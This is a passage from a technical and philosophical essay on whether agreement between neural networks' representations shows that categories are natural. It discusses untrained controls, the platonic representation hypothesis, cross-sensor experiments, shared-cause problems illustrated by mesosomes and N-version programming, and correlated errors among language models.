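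In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) ran this control on 14 language models from eight families. They gave each model 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, and compared the models' representations using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a standard measure that runs from 0 to 1. Two networks score 1 if their arrangements of the inputs differ only in position, rotation and overall size. The trained models averaged 0.612, while the same architectures with random weights averaged 0.864. A second measure, which checks whether two networks give each problem the same nearest neighbours, was also higher for the untrained models, at 0.592 compared with 0.435 for the trained ones.

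The control networks, which have learned nothing, score even higher than the models' 0.612. If a score of at least 0.612 is almost certain without any learning, then it is almost certain whether or not the models' categories are natural. Its likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so it is little evidence that the models discovered a common structure.

Trained networks may still share some of what they have learned, even if they agree less overall than untrained networks do. A single score covers the whole arrangement of the inputs, and trained networks may agree with each other about different parts of it than untrained networks do. For example, the untrained language models might group problems by length or format, and the trained ones by subject. Training would then have lowered the overall score by replacing strong agreement about something trivial with weaker agreement about something interesting.

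Chen and Bonner found a similar difference in images. Their 20 untrained networks also had universal dimensions, but the most universal ones in a late layer captured features such as broad gradients from light to dark. These dimensions had a correlation of only 0.05 with the photographs' captions, compared with 0.37 for those in the trained networks.

Usama and Chang draw the stronger conclusion that training drives language models apart from a common starting point, but other results make this doubtful as a general rule. In their own study, trained models scored 0.944 in the middle layers, so the comparison depends heavily on which layers are used. *The Platonic Defense* (2026) reports that trained networks were 30 to 100 times more aligned than random versions of the same networks, on both measures it used.

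The result can reverse within one pair of networks, depending on the measure. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) compared the language models Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 before and after training. In the middle layers, CKA was about 0.81 for the untrained versions and below 0.02 for the trained ones. A measure based on nearest neighbours gave the opposite result, with scores of 0.05 to 0.06 for the untrained versions and 0.18 to 0.30 for the trained ones. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the reversal to a few extremely large values in the trained representations, which dominate CKA but have little effect on which neighbours are nearest. This can't fully explain Usama and Chang's result, because their untrained models also scored higher on nearest neighbours. An investigator therefore has to run the control on the networks,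 inputs and measure in question rather than rely on another study's result.

Looking for the category itself in the untrained networks is more informative for questions about natural categories. Cárdenas Piepereit ran a similar check, testing whether related concepts lay closer together than unrelated ones. Related concepts were closer at every layer tested in trained Qwen2, but none of 20 tests on untrained Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 showed a significant effect. If a category appears only after training, the architecture alone did not produce it, but the data or the objective could have.

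### Similar representations, different reasoning

Networks may also represent a problem similarly but then process it differently. Usama and Chang divided each language model at the first layer where a simple classifier could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The models' average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it.

Agreement did not go with being right either. The models were more alike on problems that at most four of the 14 solved (a score of 0.897) than on problems that at least ten solved (0.830), and pairs that gave different answers were more alike than pairs that gave the same answer. Mathematics was an exception, perhaps because there are fewer ways to get a sum right than to answer a common-sense question. The usual pattern is the opposite of what one would expect if agreement came from understanding the subject, so agreement looks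 more like a product of training on the same text.

Usama and Chang also tested whether the models use the information they share. A classifier trained on one model's representations could predict whether another model would answer correctly 66 per cent of the time, only slightly better than the 62.9 per cent achieved by always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the relevant information from a model changed only 1.5 per cent of its answers. This figure is based on just five problems, but a version with 224 problems gave 5.5 per cent.

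So two networks can share a cluster that neither uses much. Such a cluster would hardly represent anything under the functional theories that Landau and Keren favour.

### Where architecture makes a difference

The controlled comparisons of image networks mostly involved large datasets of everyday objects. Architecture may matter more with smaller datasets or less familiar subjects.

Evarts, Cain and colleagues (2026), in *Inductive bias influences the spatial scale of biological features learned from images*, trained a convolutional network, a transformer, a simpler network and a Fourier neural operator from random starts on the same images. The Fourier neural operator breaks the image into waves and so processes all of it at once instead of window by window. The networks were almost the same size, and all learned to compress an image into 16 numbers, reconstruct it and estimate when it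 was taken. One dataset had 9,252 images of gastruloids, which are colonies of human stem cells that mimic an early embryo, and another had 15,000 images of simulated tumours.

The researchers then used the 16 numbers to distinguish gastruloids with normal chromosomes from those with abnormal ones. They were right about 64 per cent of the time with the convolutional network's numbers and about 69 per cent with the Fourier operator's, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The difference between the networks is well within the variation between training runs. But the two networks seemed to rely on different features. The convolutional network responded to many small, scattered patches, while the Fourier operator responded to broad regions and the overall shape of the colony.

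This comparison is properly controlled, and it gives a reason not to infer shared categories from similar accuracy. The evidence about features is weaker than the design, because it comes mostly from looking at maps of what each network responded to. Evarts and colleagues note that the Fourier operator often focused on the upper-left corner of the image, which may be a technical artefact. The transformer did barely better than guessing, probably because it had too few training images, so its results are little evidence of what transformers would learn from more data.

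Cárdenas Piepereit tested agreement between language models by training a small additional network, for each pair, to convert one model's representation of a question into the other's format. Three of the models, Qwen2, Phi-3 and Mistral, process each word using only the words before it, while the fourth, FLAN-T5, also uses the words after it. For the three pairs among Qwen2, Phi-3 and Mistral, the converted representation was closest to the correct one of 20 test questions in 45 to 50 per cent of cases. For Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, the figure was 5 per cent, the rate expected by chance.

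In a harder test, Cárdenas Piepereit inserted the converted representation into the second model while it was responding to a neutral prompt, then matched the text it wrote against the 20 questions. The transfer from Qwen2 to Phi-3 worked in 7 of 30 trials, and in none when the inserted representation came from the wrong question. Even when it worked, the model usually wrote about something related instead of answering the question. For example, after receiving a question about the number of wheels on a bicycle, it wrote about how many legs animals have. The two transfers into Mistral had no detectable effect.

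These results show that similar representations are not always interchangeable, but they are weak evidence that architecture is the reason. FLAN-T5 was the only encoder-decoder model, and it also had a different training objective and developer, so again the effects of these factors cannot be separated. Mistral and Phi-3 process text in the same direction, so direction cannot explain the failures with Mistral. Cárdenas Piepereit suggests several other possible causes, including model size and the choice of insertion layer.

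### The explanations that remain

These experiments make it unlikely that networks agree on broad categories of everyday objects because they share an architecture. Chen and Bonner found shared dimensions across 19 architectures, and some of the shared dimensions in their other networks correspond to groups such as animals and food. A common architecture is still a plausible explanation of agreement on finer features, and of agreement between networks that learn from a few thousand images.

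A shared training objective is harder to rule out as a cause of the agreement. Self-supervised networks form some of the same broad groups as supervised ones, so labels cannot be the only cause. But the training task made a large difference in Mahner and colleagues' best-controlled test of its effect. They also note that the networks they collected lean towards those suited to tasks people find useful. Classifying objects, matching captions to images and matching two views of a photograph are different objectives, but researchers adopted all of them partly because they produce representations that people can use.

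Of the possible explanations for the networks' agreement, shared training data is the one these experiments do least to rule out. Holding the data fixed isolates the effect of architecture or objective, but it also exposes every network to the quirks of the same dataset. All 19 of Chen and Bonner's architectures learned from ImageNet, as did all 35 of Wu and colleagues' networks and all 64 in Mahner and colleagues' comparison of architectures. In the earlier numerical example, a cause that affected every learner limited the likelihood ratio to 5, however many learners agreed. If the shared cause is in the photographs, training more architectures on them would not raise that limit.

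Taking away the labels does not remove this problem either, because a self-supervised network still learns from photographs that people chose and framed.

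## Varying the sensors and the training data

Testing whether networks agree only because they learned from the same photographs requires training some of them on something else. Researchers tend to call any such change a change of "modality", but the word covers three kinds of change, which rule out different explanations.

One way to vary the data is to record the same scene with different sensors. In one room, a camera, a depth scanner and a microphone respond to light, distance and air pressure. If learners form the same category from all three recordings, the category isn't an artifact of cameras, though it may still result from something peculiar to that room.

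Another approach is to keep the sensor and change the scenes. If one network learns from holiday photographs and another from satellite images, a category they share can't come from how people take holiday photographs. It could still come from something all cameras do, such as flattening a scene into two dimensions.

The remaining change is from sensor readings to text. A caption includes a dog only if the writer noticed it, thought it worth mentioning and had a word for it, whereas a microphone records a bark whether or not anybody cares about it. Comparing an image network with a language model therefore adds a human observer as well as a new kind of data.

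### The platonic representation hypothesis

The current debate largely began with *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* by Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024). In Plato's allegory, prisoners in a cave see only the shadows of real objects. Huh and colleagues compare images and text to the shadows, and argue that networks trained on either are converging on one statistical model of the reality behind both. They expect the convergence to grow with scale because a network that has to do many tasks has fewer usable representations to choose from, a larger network is more likely to find the best one, and networks tend to settle on simple solutions.

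Their main experiment used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image, they found the ten images that a vision network placed nearest to it, and for its caption, the ten captions that a language model placed nearest. The score is the share of neighbours common to both lists, averaged over all the pairs. For example, if two of the ten images nearest to a picture of a lighthouse have captions that are also among the ten nearest to the lighthouse's caption, that pair scores 0.2. Since every network has many layers, they compared the two networks' layers in pairs and kept the best score.

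Better language models aligned more closely with vision networks, in a roughly linear trend, although most of the vision networks had never learned from text. The highest score was 0.16, well above the about 0.01 expected from unrelated representations, but a typical item shared fewer than two of its ten neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap from perfect alignment is noise or a real difference. Re-analyses, including *Back into Plato's Cave* by Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) and *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026), dispute how detailed the agreement is and whether the trend continues in newer models.

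### Why different sensors could give the same representation

Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument about an idealised world of separate events. A sensor turns each event into an observation, such as an image or a sound. The learner is contrastive, which here means it learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. It gives each observation a list of numbers and scores a pair by multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding the results (the dot product).

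Suppose that a kettle and a cup each account for 1 per cent of observations. If they were unrelated, they would make up 0.01 per cent of pairs. In a kitchen they might make up 0.1 per cent of the pairs that really occur together, which is ten times as many. A learner that receives equal numbers of real and random pairs does best by treating the odds that this pair is real as 10 to 1, and the best score is the logarithm of those odds, about 2.3. For any observations *a* and *b*, the best score is

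log [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) × P(*b*))],

apart from a constant. This quantity is the pointwise mutual information of *a* and *b*. It is positive for things that occur together more often than chance would predict and negative for things that tend to occur apart. If the world is smooth enough for some set of lists to reproduce all these values, a perfectly trained learner's representation amounts to a record of how often things occur together.

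The formula contains nothing specific to images. Suppose that a camera and a microphone each produce exactly one observation for each event, and different observations for different events. Then the image of the kettle occurs as often as its sound, and every pair of images occurs as often as the matching pair of sounds. Both learners therefore have the same table of frequencies and learn the same dot products, up to a constant. The constant cancels in the calculation of distances, so the distances are also the same, and the two arrangements differ only in position, rotation or reflection.

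The argument breaks down if a sensor merges events. Suppose a household has a dog, a black cat and a white cat. The dog accounts for 10 per cent of observations and each cat for 1 per cent. The black cat occurs with the dog four times as often as chance would predict, and the white cat half as often. If the cats sound identical, the microphone records both as the same miaow, which occurs with barking 2.25 times as often as chance would predict. The camera's learner places one cat near the dog and the other far away, while the microphone's learner places a single cat at a middling distance, so no rotation can turn one arrangement into the other.

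Huh and colleagues accept this limit and suggest that learners will agree only to the extent that their inputs share information. No picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", for example. In a preliminary test, longer, more detailed captions did produce better alignment with images.

One event can also produce many observations, since people can photograph a dog from any angle and describe it in many ways. Balestriero and LeCun (2026) extend the argument to this case in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*. They study joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn to give two views of a scene similar representations without giving every input the same one. Two separate descriptions of a scene differ in wording, so a learner that uses them as views gains nothing by encoding the wording. But two crops of one photograph share a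 camera angle, so the learner may encode the angle, which has no counterpart in a caption.

Balestriero and LeCun prove that learners with different kinds of input reach the same representation, up to a rotation, if their pairs of views relate the same states of the world. They also assume that each observation determines the state it came from, and that training finds the best solution, which is unique apart from rotation. When the pairs differ between learners, they give an upper bound on the learners' disagreement that depends on how much the pairs differ. In practice, a text network trained on separate descriptions of the same scenes scored 0.184 on Huh and colleagues' test, compared with 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, a language model about 660 times as large.

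These results make agreement between unlike sensors much easier to explain. But their probabilities describe whatever reached the training data, so they don't show that the agreement reflects nature. If people decided what to record, the learners can agree perfectly about frequencies that those decisions produced.

### What people photograph and mention

In a hypothetical park, a dog is in view 20 per cent of the time and a ball 10 per cent. Both are in view 2 per cent of the time, the rate expected if they appear independently. Visitors photograph every moment when both are in view, because it makes a good picture, and one in twenty of all other moments.

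Out of 1,000 moments, 20 have both a dog and a ball, 180 have only a dog, 80 have only a ball and 720 have neither. The visitors take 20, 9, 4 and 36 photographs of these respectively, a total of 69. Dogs appear in 42 per cent of the photographs and balls in 35 per cent, so by chance they would appear together in about 15 per cent, but they do so in 29 per cent. An image network trained on the photographs and a language model trained on the captions would both learn that dogs and balls go together, so they would agree on an association that doesn't exist in the park.

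Captioned photographs also reflect people's choices about what to show and describe. Someone who photographs a dog on a lawn usually puts the dog in the middle and writes about the dog, not the lawn. An image network may then separate the dog from its surroundings partly because of the framing, and a language model may do so because of the wording. One person's idea of what matters in the scene has influenced both models. Koepke and colleagues similarly describe broad agreement between image and text networks as "expected from overlapping internet data".

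The agreement is still evidence that people's categories for animals follow visible differences. If words for animals had no connection with what animals look like, a language model's neighbours would hardly match a vision network's. But animals differ visibly in countless ways, and the match doesn't show that a learner without human guidance would have picked out the same differences.

Some striking recent evidence has a similar limit. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) examines how representations affect what a network does. For each word, it identifies the change to a language model's internal state that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. After a rotation, the same change raises the score of the matching object in an image classifier above almost all others, and the transfer also works in the opposite direction. This partly answers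 the worry that networks share clusters they never use. But the classifier, though trained without text, learned from ImageNet's labels. People chose those categories and sorted the photographs into them, so the experiment connects a network trained on human words with one trained on human classifications.

### Faces, fields and cells

Training the same network on different pictures, without text, is a cleaner way to vary the scenes. Conwell and colleagues found that the choice of training images affects how well a network predicts brain activity, but they compared networks that others had built. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026) trained their own networks in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and DINOv3*.

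They took one version of DINOv3, a self-supervised vision transformer with 300 million adjustable numbers, and trained it from scratch three times on 10 million images. Nothing varied except the type of image:

- The human-centred images came from the web, street views and ImageNet. The preprint, *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025), specifies that the web images came from public Instagram posts.
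- The satellite images were a random sample of pictures of the ground at a resolution of 0.6 metres.
- The cell images came from fluorescence microscopes and showed structures such as the nucleus and the mitochondria.

Raugel and colleagues then compared the networks with human brains. Eight people had each viewed 10,000 natural scenes in a scanner that locates brain activity precisely, and four others had viewed 22,500 images while sensors tracked the timing of their brain responses. The researchers used three scores. The encoding score is the correlation between the measured brain activity and the activity that a fitted formula predicts from the network. The spatial score is higher if the network's early layers best predict activity in brain areas near the start of the visual pathway and its late layers best predict activity in areas farther along it. The temporal score is higher if the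 early layers best predict the brain's first responses to an image and the late layers best predict its later responses.

All three scores rose during training for all three networks, even the one trained only on images of cells. The network trained on human-centred images ended with the highest scores, and it led on the encoding score in every brain region studied, from the primary visual cortex, where the cortex starts processing images, to the prefrontal cortex. The correlations are small on average. For a DINOv3 model trained on 1.7 billion human-centred images, the encoding score rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 afterwards, though it reached 0.45 at the best-predicted point in the brain.

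This is good evidence that some visual features don't depend on human photography. Nobody framed the satellite images one by one, and a cell looks nothing like a street. But the features are probably simple. Raugel and colleagues attribute the partial match in early visual areas to basic statistics that different environments share, and edges and textures are obvious candidates. A network that has seen only cells could not have formed a category of dogs, so its resemblance to the brain doesn't show whether that category is natural. Human choices also shaped the cell images, since microscopists use fluorescence to make particular structures stand out.

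The lead of the human-centred network is harder to interpret. Raugel and colleagues point out that the test images were also human-centred, so the network may have come first partly because the test resembled its training data. A network trained only on satellite images may represent faces badly, however well it represents fields and roads. The researchers also can't tell whether the lead comes from basic properties of the pictures, such as typical colours and textures, or from their meaning.

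They suggest recording people's brain responses to controlled images that aren't human-centred. If the satellite network predicted responses to satellite images best, familiarity would probably explain much of the original result. If the human-centred network still predicted them best, it would be more likely to have learned something that brains use for images in general. Until that is tested, the satellite network's lower score isn't evidence that everyday categories are unnatural.

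### Depth, sound and video

Experiments with other sensors have mostly compared them with text. Hadgi, Moschella and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Plato's Cave*, trained three kinds of network on Objaverse, a collection of more than 800,000 three-dimensional shapes. The networks received only points in space, like those from a depth scanner. Their CKA score with text networks was at most 0.12, compared with roughly 0.30 to 0.48 for images and text in Huh and colleagues' results. The highest score was with a text network that had learned to match captions with images. The same shape network scored 0.04 with RoBERTa, which learned only from text.

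Hadgi and colleagues then looked for agreement within a smaller part of each network's representation. Using 30,000 captioned shapes, they found the 50 dimensions in each network that correlated best with the other, and tested them on 500 different shapes. With RoBERTa and one of the shape networks, the correct shape was among the top five matches for a caption 42 per cent of the time, up from 1.4 per cent without this step. Guessing would succeed 1 per cent of the time. In the full representation, a computer chip was closest to stacked squares, whereas in the reduced one, a sheep was close to other animals.

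So the shape networks did contain information about kinds of object, but they mainly arranged shapes by geometry. That arrangement is only weak evidence against the naturalness of the kinds, because the networks' objectives, such as filling in missing points, reward geometry. The information about kinds isn't strong evidence in favour either, because Hadgi and colleagues used captions to find the 50 dimensions. If a shape network has any information about human categories, we should expect to find it in the part of the network that best matches human descriptions. A better test would be to choose the dimensions by comparing the shape network with an image or audio network.

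How much two learners can agree also depends on how much information their inputs share. Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*, tested this with artificial data in which they controlled this overlap. Each network had to predict a label from its own input. As more of the label depended on information that only one input contained, the highest alignment between any pair of networks fell. The same happened with real images and captions when the researchers deleted letters from the captions and replaced pixels with noise. Larger networks aligned better only when the inputs shared most of the relevant information.

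Disagreement between a camera's learner and a microphone's learner may therefore mean only that one of the sensors missed something. But strong agreement between channels as physically different as light and sound can come entirely from human convention, such as the one that connects the shape "7" with the sound "seven". Tjandrasuwita and colleagues also used a dataset that pairs images of digits with recordings of people saying them. The better the networks recognised the digits, the more closely they aligned, with correlations of 0.94 for the image networks and 0.97 for the audio networks.

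Comparing text with sound or video gives results much like those for images. Koepke and colleagues compared a language model with an audio network and a video network, using 100,000 captioned clips for each. As they added clips, agreement held steady if they counted the nearest 1 per cent as a clip's neighbours, but fell if they counted only a small fixed number, so the networks agreed more about broad groups than about details. Stronger language models aligned slightly better with video but no better with audio, which Koepke and colleagues think may be because the audio captions were so terse. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports that video and text networks agree more about which items are related than about how far apart they are.

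In *Dynamic Reflections* (2025), alignment between video and text improved when the comparison used more frames and more captions. Such experiments partly measure how much people chose to say about each clip.

### The same galaxies through different telescopes

Astronomy allows comparisons without captions, using subjects that people haven't arranged for the camera. *The Platonic Universe* (Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues, 2025) compares representations of the same galaxies from two ground-based visible-light surveys, from infrared images taken by the James Webb Space Telescope, and from spectra. A spectrum records how much light a galaxy emits at each wavelength and has none of the spatial detail of an image.

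The study covered eleven families of networks. For each network, it measured how accurately a simple formula could recover a galaxy's mass, its rate of star formation relative to its mass, and its redshift, the stretching of its light that indicates distance. Networks from which these properties could be recovered more accurately also agreed more closely about which galaxies were neighbours when the instrument changed. This held for both kinds of image comparison and for comparisons of images with spectra. In a further test on pairs of image networks, removing the directions that encode the three properties reduced agreement every time, but removing random directions did not.

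This is better evidence than image–caption agreement, because people's descriptions don't connect the two inputs. But nearly all the image networks were trained on ordinary photographs or text, with few galaxies, so they could have picked up some of the same biases. The telescopes also all view a given galaxy from the same side, so image networks could agree about how it is tilted towards us, which is unrelated to what kind of galaxy it is.

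Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues (2026) followed this up with 36 networks in *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics*. In all 139 of their comparisons between instruments, the networks agreed about neighbours more than chance would produce in at least one layer. Most of this agreement remained after allowing for brightness, colour and redshift, so those properties explain only part of it. But the formulas that estimated redshift from one telescope's images, which explained about half the variation in redshift on average within a survey, all did worse on another telescope's images than guessing the average redshift for every galaxy.

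That failure is serious for an astronomer who wants to reuse the formula, but it matters less for natural categories. If one learner's arrangement is a rotated copy of another's, both have the same clusters, but a formula written in the coordinates of one gives nonsense in the other. Duraphe and colleagues conclude that agreement about neighbours constrains how objects relate to one another but not which direction encodes a physical property. A claim about categories needs shared neighbours, although someone still has to find out what those neighbours have in common.

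### Recording a scene that nobody chose

A stronger test would use different kinds of sensors to record ordinary objects, with as little human selection as possible. An investigator could place a camera, a depth scanner and a microphone at the edge of a wood and leave them running for a year. A timer would trigger the recordings, and timestamps from a shared clock would allow the investigator to match those made at the same time.

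Each sensor would get its own network, trained from a random start without labels, captions or parts of any other trained network. The networks could learn by judging whether two clips were recorded moments apart or paired at random, as in Huh and colleagues' argument. Ideally they would learn from recordings made in different months or woods, so that a single odd event could not influence all of them.

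Each network would represent the same ten-second stretches from a period that none of them had trained on. The investigator would check whether stretches that cluster together in one network also cluster together in the others. Nobody would watch the footage to see what the clusters contain until this check was finished. If passing deer formed a cluster in all three networks, neither photographers' choices nor the English word "deer" could explain it.

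Time of day alone could, however, produce a high score. At night the camera records darkness and the microphone records owls, so their networks might agree only about whether it is day or night. Comparing stretches from the same hour and similar weather would remove most of this effect. The microphone's network might also miss deer altogether, because a deer standing still makes no sound. Training a separate network with labels, purely as a check, would show whether the sound recordings contain enough information to detect deer.

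Some human influence would remain even then, through both the placement and the design of the equipment. Engineers design most cameras and microphones around what people can see and hear. An investigator could test the influence of that design by adding a thermal camera, which responds to heat, and an ultrasonic microphone, which responds to sounds too high for human ears.

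## Checking what the learners share

Learners that differ in sensors, data, objective and architecture can still share a factor that nobody thought to vary. If that factor could produce a category by itself, the learners' agreement on the category may be pseudo-robust. Two cases from biology are worth comparing because the conclusion was false in one and true in the other.

### Many instruments, one sample

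Mesosomes, the supposed structures inside bacteria, appeared under two kinds of microscope, and the biologist Fitz-James also claimed to see them in living cells using a special stain. But Stegenga and Menon point out that his evidence relied on a shared technique for preparing samples. They call such a step an inferential bottleneck. If the preparation creates the structure, a better microscope will only show the artefact more clearly.

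Some results at the time did not fit, and biologists attributed these to differences in experimental set-up. This habit was risky because anyone who counts agreement as evidence and blames disagreement on the set-up will find robustness almost anywhere.

Avery, MacLeod and McCarty's evidence about DNA also had a bottleneck, because all six of their analyses relied on the same purification procedure. Most biologists expected the substance that transformed the bacteria to be a protein, because they thought nucleic acids were too repetitive to carry complex traits. The most telling analyses used enzymes. An enzyme that breaks down DNA destroyed the sample's power to transform bacteria, while enzymes that break down protein or RNA had no effect. Critics reasonably objected that a trace of active protein might survive the enzymes if nucleic acid covered it, but the transforming substance was in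 fact DNA.

Finding a shared cause for the learners' agreement removes the support that the agreement gave a claim, but it does not refute the claim. Suppose a category had a 10 per cent probability of being natural before anyone trained a learner, and agreement among five learners seemed to raise this to 96 per cent. If we then learn that their shared data would have made them agree whether or not the category was natural, the probability returns to 10 per cent, not to zero. Similarly, learning that five witnesses all read the same newspaper report is no reason to think the report false.

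### Hudson's alternative

The philosopher Robert Hudson draws a more radical lesson from the mesosome. He argues that agreement mattered less to the biologists than evidence from the one method they considered most reliable. Hudson recommends this "reliable process reasoning" in general. He says scientists should use their most reliable method and can safely ignore the others.

Stegenga, who reviewed Hudson's book *Seeing Things* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, replies with an example. One small randomised trial finds that a drug reduces the risk of death by 2 per cent, while ten large case-control studies, which many researchers consider a weaker method, find that it increases the risk by 1 per cent. A doctor who looked only at the trial would ignore relevant evidence.

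Stegenga is right about that, but the example also shows why Hudson's view is tempting. If doctors tend to give the drug to sicker patients, all ten case-control studies may make it look harmful for the same reason, and the tenth adds little to the first. How much the ten should count depends on whether they share this fault, and Hudson's rule doesn't account for that.

The rule is also hard to apply to learners because there is no established method for detecting natural categories that could serve as the reliable one. Part of the rule still applies, since in the earlier numerical example one learner free of the shared cause was worth more than any number of learners exposed to it. To find such a learner, an investigator first needs to know what the others share.

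### What present learners have in common

Five shared causes deserve checking in almost any comparison of current networks:

- Web data. Developers of language models and image networks gather much of their material from the same public web pages. Where the collections are open, an investigator can search them for duplicates. Where they are secret, rare mistakes can serve as a marker. If two models both repeat a misprint that appears on only a handful of pages, they probably learned from those pages or from copies of them.
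- Human selection and labelling. The 1,000-category version of ImageNet includes more than a hundred breeds of dog, so its labels force a network to make very fine distinctions among dogs. To detect the influence of labels, an experimenter can train the same network on the same photographs with different labels, or with none, and see whether the category changes. Selection is harder to detect because no single photograph shows what the photographer left out. It takes recordings that nobody selected.
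- Copying. Developers often train a new model partly on an older model's outputs, or begin from its trained settings, and they don't always say so. Copies tend to inherit mistakes, so unusually close agreement on wrong answers is a warning sign.
- The transformer design. Nearly all large language models are transformers, and so are many vision networks. The untrained control measures how much agreement the design produces before learning. But a design can also influence what a network learns, so the investigator needs a trained network of another kind as well.
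- Gradient training. Almost every current network learns by gradient descent, which calculates how each of the network's numbers should change to reduce its errors and then moves them all a small step that way. This procedure may favour some solutions over others that would work equally well. An experimenter could train a second copy of a small network by evolutionary search, which makes random changes and keeps the helpful ones. Evolutionary search is very slow for large networks, which makes this cause the hardest of the five to test at full scale.

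No list of what the learners share is complete. The biologists who modelled group selection would not have listed the assumptions that misled them, because they hardly noticed making them. But shared mistakes can still reveal an unknown shared cause. They are better evidence of one than overall agreement is, since two accurate learners will agree on most things simply because both are right.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

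Software engineers once hoped that programmers working separately would make independent mistakes. In N-version programming, several people each write a program to the same specification, a computer runs every version, and the majority output is used. Estimates of the method's reliability assumed that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

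Knight and Leveson had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, write 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They told the students not to discuss the work with one another, and accepted a program only after it passed 200 tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million simulated cases and compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly checked reference program.

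The programs were very good. Six never failed, and even the worst was right 99 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If failures were independent, the individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed together. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and one California program failed every time it did. The California program failed 936 times in a million, so if the two programs failed independently, we would expect less than one joint failure.

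Some of the shared faults came from misunderstandings that anyone might have. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson found no ambiguity in the specification that would explain the common faults. Local teaching can't explain them either, because every common fault in the preliminary analysis affected programs from both universities.

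The experiment covered one fairly small program, written by students. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that it is useless.

### Why separate work does not give separate errors

A year earlier, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had explained in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* why engineers should expect this even when the programmers have no contact with each other, as long as some inputs are harder than others.

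Let θ(*x*) be the proportion of all the programs people might write for a task that fail on input *x*. Pick two of these programs at random, without letting the first choice affect the second. On a given input each fails with probability θ(*x*), so both fail with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²],

where E stands for the average. The variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, is E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Therefore

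P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the prediction from independence. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs that occur in use are equally difficult.

Suppose programs fail half the time on a fifth of the inputs and never on the rest. The average failure rate is 0.1, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together with probability 0.01. The true probability is 0.05, because the variance of the failure rate across inputs adds 0.04. Voting doesn't help, because a majority of any odd number of programs is wrong half the time on the difficult inputs. The vote therefore fails on 10 per cent of all inputs, as a single program does. Three programs that failed independently at the same average rate would give a wrong majority only 2.8 per cent of the time.

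The formula also applies when learners find categories that aren't natural. In the earlier example, each learner finds such a category with probability 0.9 if the shared cause is present and 0.15 if it is absent. The average probability is 0.3 and the variance is 0.09, so two learners make the same false discovery with probability 0.18, twice the figure for independent learners.

"Difficulty" in this formula covers anything that makes many learners fail on the same input, from blurred photographs to a bias in the data. Shared errors show that the learners' agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests, but they don't prove copying, and finding the cause takes further work.

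Deliberate differences can do what separate work does not. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that people write by different methods. If methods *A* and *B* have difficulties θ*ₐ* and θ*ᵦ*, the variance gives way to a covariance:

P(both fail) = E[θ*ₐ*] × E[θ*ᵦ*] + Cov(θ*ₐ*, θ*ᵦ*).

The covariance between two learners' failures can be negative. If *A* fails half the time on one fifth of the inputs and *B* fails half the time on a different fifth, the two never fail together, which is better than independence. An investigator should therefore care more about whether a new learner has trouble with different inputs than about whether a different team built it.

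### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models are convenient for measuring shared errors, because researchers have thousands of multiple-choice questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. On another, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random guessing.

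Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their errors. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture, so these models may be worse at checking one another.

Random guessing is an easy baseline to beat, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and even people who had never met would tend to pick the same ones. Mistakes in the answer key could also produce agreement, since accurate models would all give the right answer and be marked wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 models all missed the same 160 questions in a set of about 12,000, and that on some of these all 37 gave the same answer. When every model gives the same "wrong" answer, it would be sensible to check the key first.

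Very close agreement on errors can show that two models are related. Kim and colleagues found that two Llama models, one of which handles images as well as text and appears to be built on the other, gave the same answer to 97 per cent of the questions that both missed. For a Google model and one from the company Writer, the figure was 99.87 per cent, and the questions both missed made up about 22 per cent of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between these two models. The match doesn't prove that they are connected, but nobody should count them as two independent learners without checking.

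These studies compare answers, but the argument about natural categories depends on representations. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examined both in 15 open models. They trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal state whether a claim is true. The classifiers were more accurate than the models' own answers, but their errors were at least as correlated between models (0.28, compared with 0.25 for the answers).

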